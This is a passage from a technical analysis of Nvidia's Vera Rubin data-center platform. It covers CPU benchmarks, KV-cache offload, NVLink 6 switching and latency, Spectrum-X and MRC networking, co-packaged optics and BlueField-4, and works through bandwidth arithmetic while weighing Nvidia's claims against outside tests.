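Bringing the cache back takes about 27 milliseconds over one GPU's half of the C2C link and 94 over PCIe. Without a stored copy, the GPU would have to process all 100,000 tokens again. For a model with 70 billion weights, that takes at least

2 × 70 × 10⁹ × 100,000 ÷ (35 × 10¹⁵) = 0.4 seconds

at Rubin's peak dense rate, before counting the attention scores. Storing the cache is thus worthwhile even over PCIe, and C2C saves a further 67 milliseconds each time a conversation resumes. A person who has just spent a minute reading will hardly notice. The saving matters more for an agent that makes hundreds of short tool calls, or for a GPU that has nothing else to do while it waits. Software can also hide part of either delay by starting the copy early.

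CPU memory is a poor place to keep a conversation's cache while the model is generating text. Reading the whole cache for each token takes about 0.6 milliseconds from HBM4, but 27 milliseconds from CPU memory over the GPU's half of the link. The slower reads alone would limit the user to fewer than 40 tokens per second. Heavy traffic from the GPUs also slows the CPU's own programs, since at the full 900 gigabytes per second it would use about three-quarters of Vera's memory bandwidth.

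### Nvidia's benchmarks and outside tests

Nvidia released most of its Vera measurements in the July white paper. The main outside results come from Michael Larabel of the Linux site Phoronix, who tested an early system in May. The table gives Vera's performance relative to each baseline.

| Workload | Baseline | Vera's result | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC CPU 2026 integer programs, two full chips | two AMD EPYC 9755 | 1.03× | Nvidia |
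| Four of these programs, per core with all cores busy | AMD EPYC 9755 | up to 1.8× | Nvidia |
| PageRank, which ranks linked items | AMD Turin, model not named | 2.6× | Nvidia |
| ClickHouse database | not named | 1.2× | Nvidia |
| Phoronix's mixed tests, average | AMD EPYC 9575F | 1.10× | Phoronix |
| Same tests | Intel Xeon 6980P | 1.55× | Phoronix |
| Same tests | Nvidia Grace | 1.63× | Phoronix |

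On SPEC CPU, an industry-standard set of test programs, Nvidia's estimated score for two Vera chips is 925, against 898 for two AMD EPYC 9755s. The Vera pair has 176 cores and the EPYC pair has 256, so each Vera core does about 50% more work. But the 9755 is a compromise between core count and core speed. ServeTheHome notes that AMD also sells chips with faster cores and others with more cores.

Both alternatives narrow or reverse Vera's lead. In official results, the EPYC 9575F, one of AMD's fast-core models, reaches 4.8 to 5.0 points per core, against Nvidia's estimate of 5.3 for Vera. AMD systems with the most cores score over 1,200 in total, and even the 9755 exceeds 1,000 with AMD's own compiler. Nvidia used the general-purpose GNU compiler for both chips, which makes its comparison more even but leaves out tuning that AMD's customers can use. Vera may also have room to improve. In November,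 Nvidia reported gains of up to 39% from tuning software for the chip (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia claims Vera CPU can gain up to 39% performance boost*).

The four programs in the second row include the Python interpreter and a compiler. Nvidia calls them "agentic benchmarks", but they run some of the software an agent might use without running an agent. Nvidia also claims in the white paper that Vera makes reinforcement learning 1.8 times as fast. Cozma and Lam dismiss the evidence as "an unlabeled pictogram".

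They take Phoronix's results more seriously and conclude that Olympus is a fast core, while listing the test's limits. Nvidia decided which kinds of programs Larabel could run and did not let him monitor power or clock speed, and he had only one day with a pre-production system. Tom's Hardware noted that Vera did not come first in most of the individual tests, although it was usually close to the EPYCs.

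Later tests had similar results. According to TweakPC's *NVIDIA*, Phoronix ran scientific programs on a two-chip Vera system in October, and the system did best where memory bandwidth mattered most. That month, Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Nvidia’s Vera CPU for the data center* found that Vera led in Python and had unmatched memory bandwidth. It also noted that no standard benchmark yet measures an agent's CPU work from start to finish.

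In Nvidia's newest efficiency claims, *Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds* (Coutand, 2026) reports that in a 100-megawatt data center, Vera supports 1.6 times as many agents per watt as the fastest x86 chip and runs agents at twice the speed of the most efficient one. Each ratio uses the rival chip's weaker measure. Coutand calls Vera's efficiency "leading" but gives no figure comparing its agents per watt with those of the most efficient x86 chip, which an operator short of electricity would want.

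### Vera without Rubin, and Rubin without Vera

Nvidia also sells Vera without GPUs, in one- and two-chip servers and in a liquid-cooled rack of 256 CPUs. In the two-chip servers, NVLink-C2C connects the CPUs to each other. The CPU rack has 22,528 cores, about seven times as many as an NVL72, and Nvidia recommends it for running large numbers of sandboxes.

Such sandboxes reach the GPUs over a network and don't use the shared address space. They benefit from Vera's fast cores and memory, but an x86 chip with equally good cores could replace Vera there. The coherent link helps only the CPUs beside the GPUs, and those CPUs mainly launch kernels and move data.

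Rubin GPUs can also run without Vera, as in the HGX Rubin NVL8 and Oracle's planned Xeon-hosted clusters. ServeTheHome believes Nvidia wants to discourage such configurations. Customers who choose x86 hosts lose the shared address space but can keep their existing x86 software. The loss may be small for a service that seldom moves KV caches.

The fairest test would run the same model on the same Rubin GPUs with each kind of host, but no such result seems to be public. Comparing an NVL8 with an NVL72 would not isolate the host's effect, because the NVL8's GPUs also have slower memory and each connects to only seven others over NVLink.

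## NVLink 6: connecting 72 GPUs inside the rack

In an NVL72, each Rubin GPU can reach the other 71 over NVLink. NVLink 6 carries twice as much data per GPU as the version in the Blackwell racks. How much a model gains from this depends on how much data its GPUs exchange and on latency, the delay in every exchange, however small.

### The traffic of one expert layer

DeepSeek-V3, an open mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a useful example because Nvidia has published measurements that use its dimensions. It represents each token as a vector of 7,168 numbers and has 256 experts in each expert layer, of which it uses 8 per token. Suppose 64 GPUs share the model, so that each holds four experts from every expert layer. Each GPU also has its own group of users and does the attention step for their tokens. Nvidia's *Optimizing MoE Communication with One Sided AlltoAll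 Over NVLink* calls the two exchanges in each expert layer dispatch and combine. In dispatch, each copy of a token's vector uses 8-bit numbers and takes 7,168 bytes. In combine, the token's own GPU fetches the experts' results and adds them up using the router's weights. Each result is a vector of 16-bit numbers and takes 14,336 bytes.

If the eight experts are on eight other GPUs, one token in one layer causes this much traffic:

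8 × 7,168 + 8 × 14,336 = 172,032 bytes

DeepSeek-V3 has 58 such layers, so the total is about 10 megabytes per token. When two of a token's experts are on the same GPU, they share one copy, but with four experts per GPU this happens too rarely to matter much. Sending the tokens out in NVFP4 would reduce the total by only about 15%, because two-thirds of the traffic is the results being sent back. Nvidia normally leaves the results in 16 bits, since rounding them would change the model's output.

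The next table compares how long this traffic takes on the rack's two networks when each GPU has 128 tokens to process, assuming that the links run at full speed and the router spreads the tokens evenly.

| | NVLink 6 | Scale-out network |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per GPU, one direction | 1,800 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
| Dispatch, one layer | 4 microseconds | 37 microseconds |
| Combine, one layer | 8 microseconds | 73 microseconds |
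| Both, all 58 layers | 0.7 milliseconds | 6.4 milliseconds |

A service that gives each user 100 tokens per second has 10 milliseconds for each decode step. The exchanges would take 7% of that time over NVLink and 64% over the scale-out network, although software can overlap some of the communication with other work in both cases.

The example also shows why every GPU needs to reach every other at the same speed. A token's experts can be on any of the GPUs, and the token's own GPU can't finish the layer until the last result arrives. If the 64 GPUs were split across eight servers of eight, only 7 of the 63 other GPUs would be in the same server, so almost 90% of the copies would have to use the slower network between servers. The remaining copies would arrive sooner, but the GPU would still have to wait for the others.

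Traffic can be uneven even when every GPU has equally fast links. If one GPU's experts attract twice the average number of tokens, its incoming links need twice as long to deliver them, and all the other GPUs wait. Operators can reduce this problem by copying popular experts onto several GPUs.

### One link to every switch

The rack's Rubin GPUs connect to each other only through 36 NVLink 6 switch chips, which sit in nine trays of four. Each GPU has 36 links, one to each switch chip, so any two GPUs are exactly one switch apart. To send a large block of data, a GPU divides it among all 36 links, and each switch passes its share to the destination. Technicians can replace a switch tray while the rack is running because each GPU loses only a ninth of its NVLink bandwidth.

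The GB300 NVL72 has the same layout with half as many parts. According to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), each of its GPUs has 18 links to 18 switch chips, with two chips in each of nine trays.

Published bandwidth figures for NVLink are confusing for two reasons. As with NVLink-C2C, Nvidia adds the two directions together, whereas the networking industry normally quotes one, as SemiAnalysis points out. Figures for GPUs are also usually in bytes, and those for switch chips in bits, with eight bits to a byte. This table puts them side by side:

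| | Links | One direction, in bits | One direction, in bytes | Both directions, in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 1 | 400 Gb/s | 50 GB/s | 100 GB/s |
| One GPU | 36 | 14.4 Tb/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| One switch chip | 72 | 28.8 Tb/s | 3.6 TB/s | 7.2 TB/s |
| Whole rack | 2,592 | 1,037 Tb/s | 130 TB/s | 259 TB/s |

The number 3.6 appears twice with different meanings. It is a GPU's bandwidth in both directions and a switch chip's bandwidth in one. Nvidia rounds the total for the rack to 260 terabytes per second, and the GPUs and the switches both lead to it:

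72 GPUs × 3.6 TB/s = 259.2 TB/s

36 switches × 28.8 Tb/s ÷ 8 × 2 directions = 259.2 TB/s

Nvidia also states on its NVLink page that the switches connect "every GPU pair" at 3.6 terabytes per second. A pair can reach that rate only when it is communicating with no other GPU. A GPU sending to all 71 others at once can send only about 25 gigabytes per second to each.

Chu and colleagues point out that each NVLink 6 switch chip has the same bandwidth as its predecessor, 28.8 terabits per second in each direction. The rack's bandwidth doubled because Nvidia doubled the number of switch chips from 18 to 36. The GPU had to change because it needs 36 links to reach them all. Keeping each switch at the old bandwidth let Nvidia continue to make it as a single die, which is simpler than joining several.

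The eight-GPU HGX Rubin NVL8 uses the same switch chip. Its GPUs have 288 links in total, which connect to four switches with 72 links each.

### Two signals on one pair of wires

The links between GPU trays and switch trays are copper. Each signal travels over a pair of wires, and Chu and colleagues put the number of cables behind a Blackwell rack at about 5,000. NVLink 6 doubles the number of links without adding any. In the Blackwell racks a link uses four pairs, two for each direction. In Vera Rubin it uses two pairs, and each carries signals in both directions at the same time:

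Blackwell: 72 GPUs × 18 links × 4 pairs = 5,184 pairs

Vera Rubin: 72 GPUs × 36 links × 2 pairs = 5,184 pairs

When two signals travel in opposite directions on one pair of wires, their voltages add up. If a GPU sends a signal of strength 5 while one of strength 2 arrives from the switch, the GPU's end of the pair carries 7. A circuit there subtracts its copy of the outgoing signal, which leaves the incoming 2. The switch does the same at its end.

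The subtraction has to be very exact because the incoming signal has weakened, while the outgoing one is still at its strongest. According to Chu and colleagues, a slight timing error in the copy can make a link fail. They say chipmakers already used this signaling between neighboring dies, over less than 5 millimeters, and Nvidia has extended it to at least a meter of copper. This signaling also tolerates less loss, so the switch boards need better materials.

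Nvidia's other options for doubling the bandwidth also had drawbacks. With ordinary signaling, the rack would have needed about 10,000 cables, and the 5,000 in the Blackwell racks had already caused reliability problems. A wider rack, like AMD's Helios, would have fit more cables, but the longer paths on its circuit boards would have weakened the signals.

### Adding numbers inside the switch

The switches can do arithmetic as well as pass data on, a feature Nvidia calls SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol). It is meant mainly for the all-reduce in tensor parallelism, which adds up the GPUs' partial results.

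Suppose that four GPUs each hold four numbers and all of them need the column totals:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| GPU 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| GPU 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPU 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

In a common method without SHARP, each GPU adds up one column. In the first round, GPU 1 sends its numbers for columns 2, 3 and 4 to the GPUs that add up those columns, and receives 3, 2 and 0 for column 1. It adds its own 1 and, in the second round, sends the total, 6, to the three other GPUs. Each GPU therefore sends six numbers, three in each round.

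With SHARP, GPU 1 requests the total of column 1 from a switch. The switch fetches one number from each of the four GPUs, adds them and returns 6. GPU 1 then sends the 6 back to the switch once, and the switch copies it to all the GPUs. Once all four columns are done, each GPU has sent five numbers, one from each column and one total.

Saving one number in six is modest, but the saving grows with the number of GPUs. For N GPUs, each sends 2(N − 1) pieces without SHARP and N + 1 with it:

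| GPUs | Without SHARP | With SHARP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 17% |
| 8 | 14 | 9 | 36% |
| 72 | 142 | 73 | 49% |

This probably explains Nvidia's claim that SHARP can cut all-reduce traffic by "up to 50%", a limit that only large groups of GPUs approach. Nvidia also claims SHARP can shorten tensor-parallel execution by up to 20% in large-scale AI workloads. It says results depend on the model, how operators divide it, the number of GPUs involved and the settings of NCCL, Nvidia's communication library.

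Each switch tray can do 14.4 trillion 8-bit operations per second (14.4 teraflops), or 3.6 trillion per switch chip. A Rubin GPU can do far more, 17,500 teraflops in the same format, but the switch chip is fast enough to add numbers as they arrive. It receives up to 3.6 terabytes per second, which requires 3.6 trillion additions per second if every byte is an 8-bit number that needs one addition.

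The Blackwell racks also have SHARP, though with half as many switch chips, so its savings are not gains over Blackwell. SHARP does little for the expert layer described above, where every token has a different set of eight destinations. In Nvidia's software for that exchange, the GPU that holds the token adds up the results itself.

### Counted writes

A GPU can write data straight into another GPU's memory over NVLink, but the receiver then has to find out when the data is complete. ServeTheHome's report from Hot Chips contrasts the methods that Blackwell and Rubin use. On Blackwell, the usual sequence is this:

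1. The sending GPU writes the data into the receiver's memory.
2. It runs a memory barrier, an instruction that makes it wait until all of those writes have taken effect.
3. It writes a flag, a small number that means "finished".
4. The receiver, which has been checking the flag over and over, sees it change and starts to use the data.

The barrier is necessary because the writes can take different routes and arrive in any order. Without it, the flag could arrive before some of the data, and the receiver would calculate with old values.

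On Rubin, the receiving GPU counts the writes as they arrive. The data is complete when the count reaches the expected number. The writes can arrive in any order, so the sender needs neither the barrier nor the flag. Counted writes remove both the wait for confirmation that the data has arrived and the time it then takes to send the flag.

Measurements on Blackwell give an idea of how much time this could save. Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026), in *Every Microsecond Matters*, a study by ETH Zürich and Nvidia, found that a write from one GPU in a GB200 rack takes 0.79 microseconds to take effect in another. If the confirmation takes as long, the Blackwell sequence involves three such delays, or about 2.4 microseconds, and a counted write involves one. The table adds the time the data itself needs at 1.8 terabytes per second, and assumes that NVLink 6 has the same basic delay:

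| Size of message | Time for the data | Barrier and flag, total | Counted writes, total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 kilobytes | 0.01 microseconds | 2.4 microseconds | 0.8 microseconds | 66% |
| 1.8 megabytes | 1 microsecond | 3.4 microseconds | 1.8 microseconds | 47% |
| 18 megabytes | 10 microseconds | 12.4 microseconds | 10.8 microseconds | 13% |

The saving is the same 1.6 microseconds each time, so it matters most for small messages, and decode sends many of them. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model with 80 layers, normally needs two all-reduces per layer under tensor parallelism, or 160 per token. Saving 1.6 microseconds on each would cut about 0.25 milliseconds per token. This would be a large gain, because four Rubin GPUs sharing the model in NVFP4 need only about 0.5 milliseconds to read all its weights.

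But programmers had already found ways to avoid the barrier on Blackwell. One is to attach a flag to every 8 bytes of data so the receiver can tell when each piece has arrived. This doubles the amount of data to send. Another is to fill the receiver's memory with a value that never occurs in real data and wait for it to change, which requires resetting the memory before each reuse.

Shen and colleagues used such methods to cut the average time for small all-reduces among four GB200 GPUs from 11 microseconds, with NCCL's older ring method, to 2.4 microseconds. They calculate a hardware minimum of 1.4 microseconds. In their test of Llama-3.1-70B with eight users and very long contexts, the time between tokens fell by 8.7%. Across several models, their best settings reduced it by 7% to 13%.

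Counted writes will therefore save less against well-tuned Blackwell software than the table suggests. They should still give a similar speed without extra flags or reserved values, and for larger messages too. However, the receiver must know how many writes to expect. That number is fixed in an all-reduce, but in the dispatch step of an expert layer it depends on the router's choices. Nvidia's July article on the GPU does not explain how software should handle this.

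### How long an exchange really takes

Nvidia says that NVLink 6 provides up to twice the throughput for exchanges like those in an expert layer. Its measurements on a GB200 rack suggest that few decode batches will see the full doubling. Nvidia measured the dispatch and combine steps across 64 GPUs, using DeepSeek-V3's dimensions. The last column is an estimate that assumes the time needed for a single token is fixed overhead and that doubling the bandwidth halves the remaining time.

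| Tokens per GPU | Ideal time at full link speed | Measured on GB200 | Estimate with twice the bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 microseconds | 60 microseconds | 60 microseconds |
| 128 | 24 microseconds | 86 microseconds | 73 microseconds |
| 2,048 | 391 microseconds | 771 microseconds | 416 microseconds |

With one token per GPU, almost all of the 60 microseconds is overhead, so more bandwidth wouldn't help. Over 58 layers, these exchanges take 3.5 milliseconds, which would keep each user below about 290 tokens per second even if the rest of the model took no time. With 128 tokens, doubling the bandwidth makes the exchange about 18% faster. Only the largest batch, which resembles prefill more than decode, comes close to the promised doubling.

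Part of this overhead is the synchronization that counted writes are meant to shorten. Nvidia's software runs a barrier at the end of the dispatch step and another at the start of the combine step. The rest includes starting the kernels and working out where each token has to go, which counted writes do not shorten.

Latency was a weakness of Blackwell. Ibarra and colleagues write that its NVLink latency is "multiple times higher" than that of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and call the improvement in Rubin "a huge deal". They give no figures for any of the chips, and published numbers for Blackwell depend on what each test includes. Shen and colleagues' figure of 0.79 microseconds covers only the one-way delay. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports a median of 3.7 microseconds for a short write between B200 GPUs, and 14.5 microseconds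 with link encryption turned on.

No measured NVLink latency for Rubin appears to be public as of early December 2026. Nvidia's July article calls counted writes a "lower-latency mechanism" but gives no number. At Hot Chips, Nvidia claimed "10x lower latency" for NVLink, but the comparison was with Ethernet as a scale-up network, so it does not show the improvement over Blackwell. Together AI's tests on Rubin in September covered only matrix multiplication.

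## ConnectX-9 and Spectrum-6: the network beyond the rack

A GPU exchanges data with anything outside its rack through the ConnectX-9 adapters in the compute trays. The adapters send the data through one or more switches. Nvidia's chip for these switches, Spectrum-6, is not part of the NVL72, and a customer can buy switches from another company instead.

Training puts the heaviest load on this network. Suppose many racks each hold a copy of a model with 70 billion weights and train it on different data. At every step, each rack calculates a gradient, a correction for every weight, and the racks must average their gradients before they continue. In 16-bit numbers, a gradient takes up 140 gigabytes, or 1.9 gigabytes for each of a rack's 72 GPUs. In an ordinary two-round all-reduce, each GPU sends nearly twice its portion, about 3.9 gigabytes, which takes 19 milliseconds at the adapters' full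 speed.

Software can overlap much of that time with arithmetic, but a single late transfer holds up every GPU in the job, so the slowest transfer matters more than the average one. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al., 2026) describes jobs at OpenAI in which 75,000 GPUs work in lockstep.

Inference traffic leaves the rack when an operator runs prefill on one group of machines and decode on another, because the KV cache has to move between them. The 12-gigabyte cache of a 100,000-token conversation takes about 60 milliseconds to cross the network if one GPU sends all of it.

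### Two adapters per GPU

A ConnectX-9 carries 800 gigabits per second in each direction, through one port or split among up to eight, according to Nvidia's datasheet *ConnectX-9 SuperNIC*. It uses remote direct memory access (RDMA) to transfer data from one GPU's memory to another's without making the CPUs copy it. Chu and colleagues call the chip largely a refinement of ConnectX-8. The main change they list is 800-gigabit Ethernet over four 200-gigabit lanes, a speed that ConnectX-8 offered only with InfiniBand, a rival type of network.

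Each Rubin GPU in an NVL72 has two adapters, for a total of 1.6 terabits per second each way. Its NVLink connections carry 14.4, which accounts for the ninefold drop at the edge of the rack:

| | NVLink, per GPU | Outside network, per GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | 7.2 Tb/s | 0.8 Tb/s | 9 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 14.4 Tb/s | 1.6 Tb/s | 9 |
| HGX Rubin NVL8 | 14.4 Tb/s | 0.8 Tb/s | 18 |

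The drop is no steeper than it was on the GB300.

Delay also increases outside the rack. Using ConnectX-8 adapters, Araujo and colleagues measured 5.1 microseconds for a two-byte message through one switch and 6.5 through three. Shen and colleagues measured 0.79 microseconds for an NVLink write on a GB200, although the two tests did not time exactly the same steps.

On the GB300, the GPU had its own PCIe connection to a ConnectX-8. In Vera Rubin, data from the GPU first crosses NVLink-C2C to the Vera CPU and then continues over PCIe to the adapter. Chu and colleagues explain that Rubin lacks the PCIe bandwidth for two ConnectX-9s. Its PCIe interface is specified at 128 gigabytes per second each way, and two adapters need 200. At full speed, network traffic uses 44% of a GPU's half of the C2C link, leaving less bandwidth for moving KV caches to and from Vera's memory.

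### When many GPUs send at once

A large network has many equally good paths between two machines. An ordinary Ethernet switch chooses one by calculating a hash, a scrambled number, from the addresses in each packet. All packets of a connection therefore take the same path and arrive in order. With thousands of small connections the load evens out, but AI jobs have a few very large ones. If four connections choose among four links at random, the chance that each gets a link to itself is

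4! ÷ 4⁴ = 24 ÷ 256 ≈ 9%

In the other 91% of cases at least two connections share a link, while another link is idle.

Better routing can't solve incast, in which several machines send to the same one at once. If eight adapters each send 800 gigabits per second toward a single 800-gigabit port, the switch receives 5.6 terabits per second more than it can pass on. That is 0.7 megabytes per microsecond, so a 100-microsecond burst leaves 70 megabytes waiting in the switch, if it has room for them. A popular expert in a mixture-of-experts model can cause such a burst.

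Ethernet's usual remedies for congestion have drawbacks. With explicit congestion notification (ECN), a switch marks packets when a queue passes a certain length, and the receiver signals the sender to slow down. Nvidia's *Networking for the Era of AI* (2025) argues that during AI bursts this signal can arrive after the buffer has overflowed. With priority flow control, a switch that is running out of buffer space makes its neighbors pause sending. This avoids losing packets, but the neighbors' queues then fill up, and the delay can spread to jobs that had no part in the burst.

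### How the adapter and the switch cooperate

Nvidia sells its Ethernet switches and adapters as a combination called Spectrum-X. In a technical post from August 2026, Nvidia describes three mechanisms:

- Adaptive routing takes place in the switch. It checks the queues at all suitable exit ports more than once per microsecond and sends each packet through the port with the shortest queue. Packets then arrive out of order, so the receiving adapter writes each one directly to its proper place in memory.
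- Paced sending takes place in the adapter. The switch marks packets only if adaptive routing has run out of better ports and the queue is still growing. The sending adapter combines these marks with telemetry of its own, from probes that measure the round-trip time, and adjusts its speed. In the incast example, each of the eight senders would have to slow to about 100 gigabits per second.
- Plane balancing is for sites that build several separate networks, or planes, side by side and connect every adapter to all of them. For each packet, the adapter rules out planes that are congested or broken, then chooses the one with the shortest queue at its own ports.

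This falls short of Nvidia's January claim to prevent queues, because the switch signals senders to slow down only after a queue starts growing.

The same mechanisms help isolate jobs from one another. Nvidia simulated the training of DeepSeek-V3 with and without other traffic on the network. On standard Ethernet, the other traffic lengthened a training step from 735 milliseconds to 1.18 seconds. On Spectrum-X, a step took 668 milliseconds either way. Spectrum-X thus shortened a step by 9% on a quiet network and 43% on a busy one. It should therefore help a cloud company with many customers more than a laboratory that gives its whole network to one job.

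### What requires Nvidia chips at both ends

ConnectX-9 works with standard Ethernet, and Nvidia's user manual lists it as compatible with switches from 25 to 800 gigabits per second. Google connects its Vera Rubin racks through ConnectX-9 adapters and its own Virgo network. Chu and colleagues expected Meta to use switches built on Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, which matches Spectrum-6 in bandwidth. Spectrum-6 also follows Ethernet standards and runs open network software.

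Spectrum-X's full set of features requires both Nvidia switches and Nvidia adapters. For the previous generation, *Large-Scale AI in Telecom* (2025) lists switches with a Spectrum-4 chip or later and particular BlueField-3 and ConnectX-8 adapters. The adapter matters because one that follows the older RDMA standard for Ethernet needs packets to arrive in order. When a packet goes missing, the sender resends it and everything after it. Sending each packet by a different path would deliver packets out of order and cause constant resending.

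Customers can now get similar functions from other suppliers, however. Sohan, Spada and colleagues (2026), in *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport*, describe an open protocol that engineers from AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI developed together. MRC lets the adapter choose the path:

1. The sending adapter puts a number in each packet's header and changes it from one packet to the next. An ordinary switch includes this number in its hash, so the packets spread over many paths.
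2. Each packet carries its own memory address, and the receiving adapter writes it there immediately.
3. The receiver reports exactly which packets are missing, and the sender repeats only those.
4. The sender temporarily avoids a path whose packets return congestion marks. If a packet disappears, it stops using the path until test packets get through.

Araujo and colleagues ran MRC on adapters from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. One of their largest clusters combines ConnectX-8 adapters with switches based on both Nvidia and Broadcom chips. In a test between two machines with Nvidia parts, MRC reached 96% of the link's rated speed. During the 75,000-GPU job, a switch in the upper level stopped forwarding packets. Throughput dipped briefly but recovered before the switch restarted.

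Nvidia's pairing is therefore not the only way to spread packets over many paths, but its method has some advantages. Its switches react to a growing queue within hundreds of nanoseconds, while an MRC sender has to wait for feedback from the receiver. It also works better when the network's planes have unequal capacity. If one of eight planes loses 20% of its capacity, Spectrum-X can still use 97.5% of the total, but a system that always loads the planes equally falls to 80%. OpenAI's use of MRC loads them equally, and Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that a badly damaged plane would slow everything, although they have not seen this happen in production.

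At Hot Chips, Nvidia said that Spectrum-X averages gradients up to 14 times as fast as "off-the-shelf Ethernet" and dispatches tokens to experts 3.5 times as fast, according to ServeTheHome. A comparison with MRC on another company's chips would be more useful to a large buyer. Nvidia supports both MRC and its own protocol on Spectrum-X hardware.

### How far two levels of Spectrum-6 can reach

A Spectrum-6 chip has 512 lanes of 200 gigabits per second:

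512 × 200 = 102,400 Gb/s, or 102.4 Tb/s

This is twice the bandwidth of the Spectrum-4 chip in Nvidia's comparison. An operator can use the lanes as 512 slow ports or combine them into fewer fast ones, and that choice determines how many GPUs the network can reach.

In a two-level network, the lower switches connect to GPUs and the upper ones connect the lower switches to each other. To avoid a bottleneck, a lower switch with *k* ports uses half of them for GPUs and half for upper switches. Each upper switch can connect *k* lower ones. The network therefore has room for

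*k* × *k* ÷ 2 = *k*² ÷ 2 endpoints

With 512 ports, that is 131,072 endpoints. An endpoint here is one 200-gigabit connection, and a Rubin GPU needs eight of them to use its full 1.6 terabits per second. The operator therefore builds eight identical planes and connects every GPU to all of them.

| Speed of each port | Ports per switch | Planes | GPUs reached with two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 Gb/s | 64 | 1 | 2,048 |
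| 800 Gb/s | 128 | 2 | 8,192 |
| 400 Gb/s | 256 | 4 | 32,768 |
| 200 Gb/s | 512 | 8 | 131,072 |

The largest version could connect about 1,820 NVL72 racks. Each plane would need 512 lower and 256 upper switches, so all eight planes would need 6,144 switches.

Spectrum-6 doubles the bandwidth per GPU but does not raise this limit. Araujo and colleagues calculate the same 131,072 GPUs for older 51.2-terabit switches with 512 ports of 100 gigabits, because each GPU then needed only 800 gigabits per second.

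Araujo and colleagues calculate that their two-level design needs two-thirds as many optical parts and three-fifths as many switches as a three-level network. Packets also pass through at most three switches instead of five. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's experience with large clusters, concludes that the layout of the network matters as much as the protocol. A buyer can get the benefits of the layout with any switch that has enough ports.

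The drawback is the cabling, since each GPU's fibers have to fan out to eight switches, usually through separate boxes that sort them. Nvidia's SN6800 switch simplifies this by sorting the fibers inside the same chassis that holds its four Spectrum-6 chips.

### Co-packaged optics

Most of the longer links in such a network are optical fibers. A pluggable transceiver, a removable module at the front of the switch, converts electrical signals to light. The signal degrades as it crosses the circuit board and several connectors to reach the module, so the module needs a processor that uses a lot of power to restore it. With co-packaged optics, the converters are on the same package as the switch chip. A Spectrum-6 package has 32 converters, each handling 3.2 terabits per second. The lasers are in separate units.

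Nvidia says that this lowers the signal loss from about 22 decibels to about 4 and makes "signal integrity" up to 64 times better. Each 10 decibels is a factor of ten in power, so the difference of 18 decibels is

10^(18 ÷ 10) ≈ 63

The arithmetic is right for power. About 0.6% of the signal's power survives a 22-decibel loss, and 40% survives a 4-decibel loss. But signal integrity also depends on noise and interference between neighboring wires, which this figure does not measure. Nvidia calls the loss optical, but StorageReview's *The Network Is the Accelerator* attributes the 22 decibels to the electrical path, which makes more sense.

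Nvidia also claims about five times better network power efficiency. This seems to cover only the optical parts, since in July Nvidia made the comparison with pluggable transceivers. StorageReview reports a smaller improvement, a factor of 3.3, from 30 watts per port for pluggable optics to 9 for co-packaged optics. Chu and colleagues also estimate a saving of about 70%, which they calculate would reduce the network's power by 10% and the whole cluster's by only about 1% in a three-level cluster of HGX Rubin NVL8 servers.

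Reliability may be a better reason to buy co-packaged optics. In a 50,000-GPU job that Araujo and colleagues describe, a fault in one transceiver cut throughput by about a quarter for a minute. Nvidia claims co-packaged optics run ten times as long between interruptions. Chu and colleagues found early laboratory results from Meta encouraging but wanted more field tests.

They expected the pluggable version of Spectrum-6 to be more common. By July 2026, CoreWeave had installed the SN6600-LD, a liquid-cooled pluggable model, for its Vera Rubin racks. CoreWeave was also among the first to adopt Nvidia's co-packaged switches, along with Lambda and Oracle. Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Tesla and Nebius were adopting Spectrum-6 too, but Nvidia did not say which optics they chose. Without shipment figures for the two versions, the forecast remains unconfirmed.

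### InfiniBand

ConnectX-9 can also connect to InfiniBand, which Nvidia sells under the name Quantum. InfiniBand is designed not to drop packets when the network is busy, and its switches can add numbers with SHARP, as the NVLink switches do. Nvidia says a 400-gigabit InfiniBand network with SHARP performs better on these sums than an 800-gigabit network without it.

Chu and colleagues report that InfiniBand was more popular than Ethernet for H100 and GB200 systems, but that Nvidia is now promoting Ethernet aggressively. Nvidia's current InfiniBand switches are more popular with smaller AI cloud companies than with hyperscalers. Each switch has 144 ports running at 800 gigabits per second, so two levels of switches can connect 10,368 GPUs. A third level raises the limit to 746,496 but requires more switches and longer paths.

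## BlueField-4 and the storage of context

An AI data center has one network that joins its GPUs and a separate front-end network that brings in users' requests and stored files. In Nvidia's reference design, each compute tray of an NVL72 connects to the front-end network through one BlueField-4. This chip is a data processing unit (DPU), a separate computer that runs networking, storage and security software so the host does not have to.

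When a cloud customer's program saves a file to what looks like a local drive, a host CPU without a DPU may have to encrypt the data, check it against firewall rules and send it to a storage system elsewhere. A DPU can imitate the drive and handle these tasks itself. This leaves the host's cores free for the customer's work and keeps the operator's software where the customer can't reach it.

Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia built BlueField-4 by putting its existing Grace CPU die in a package with a ConnectX-9 die, instead of designing a special chip as it had for BlueField-3. A full Grace has 72 cores and BlueField-4 uses 64, so Nvidia can presumably use dies with a few faulty cores. Nvidia compares the two generations:

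| | BlueField-3 | BlueField-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Network bandwidth | 400 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s |
| Arm cores | 16 | 64 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 75 GB/s | 250 GB/s |
| Storage operations per second, 4 KB each | 10 million | 20 million |

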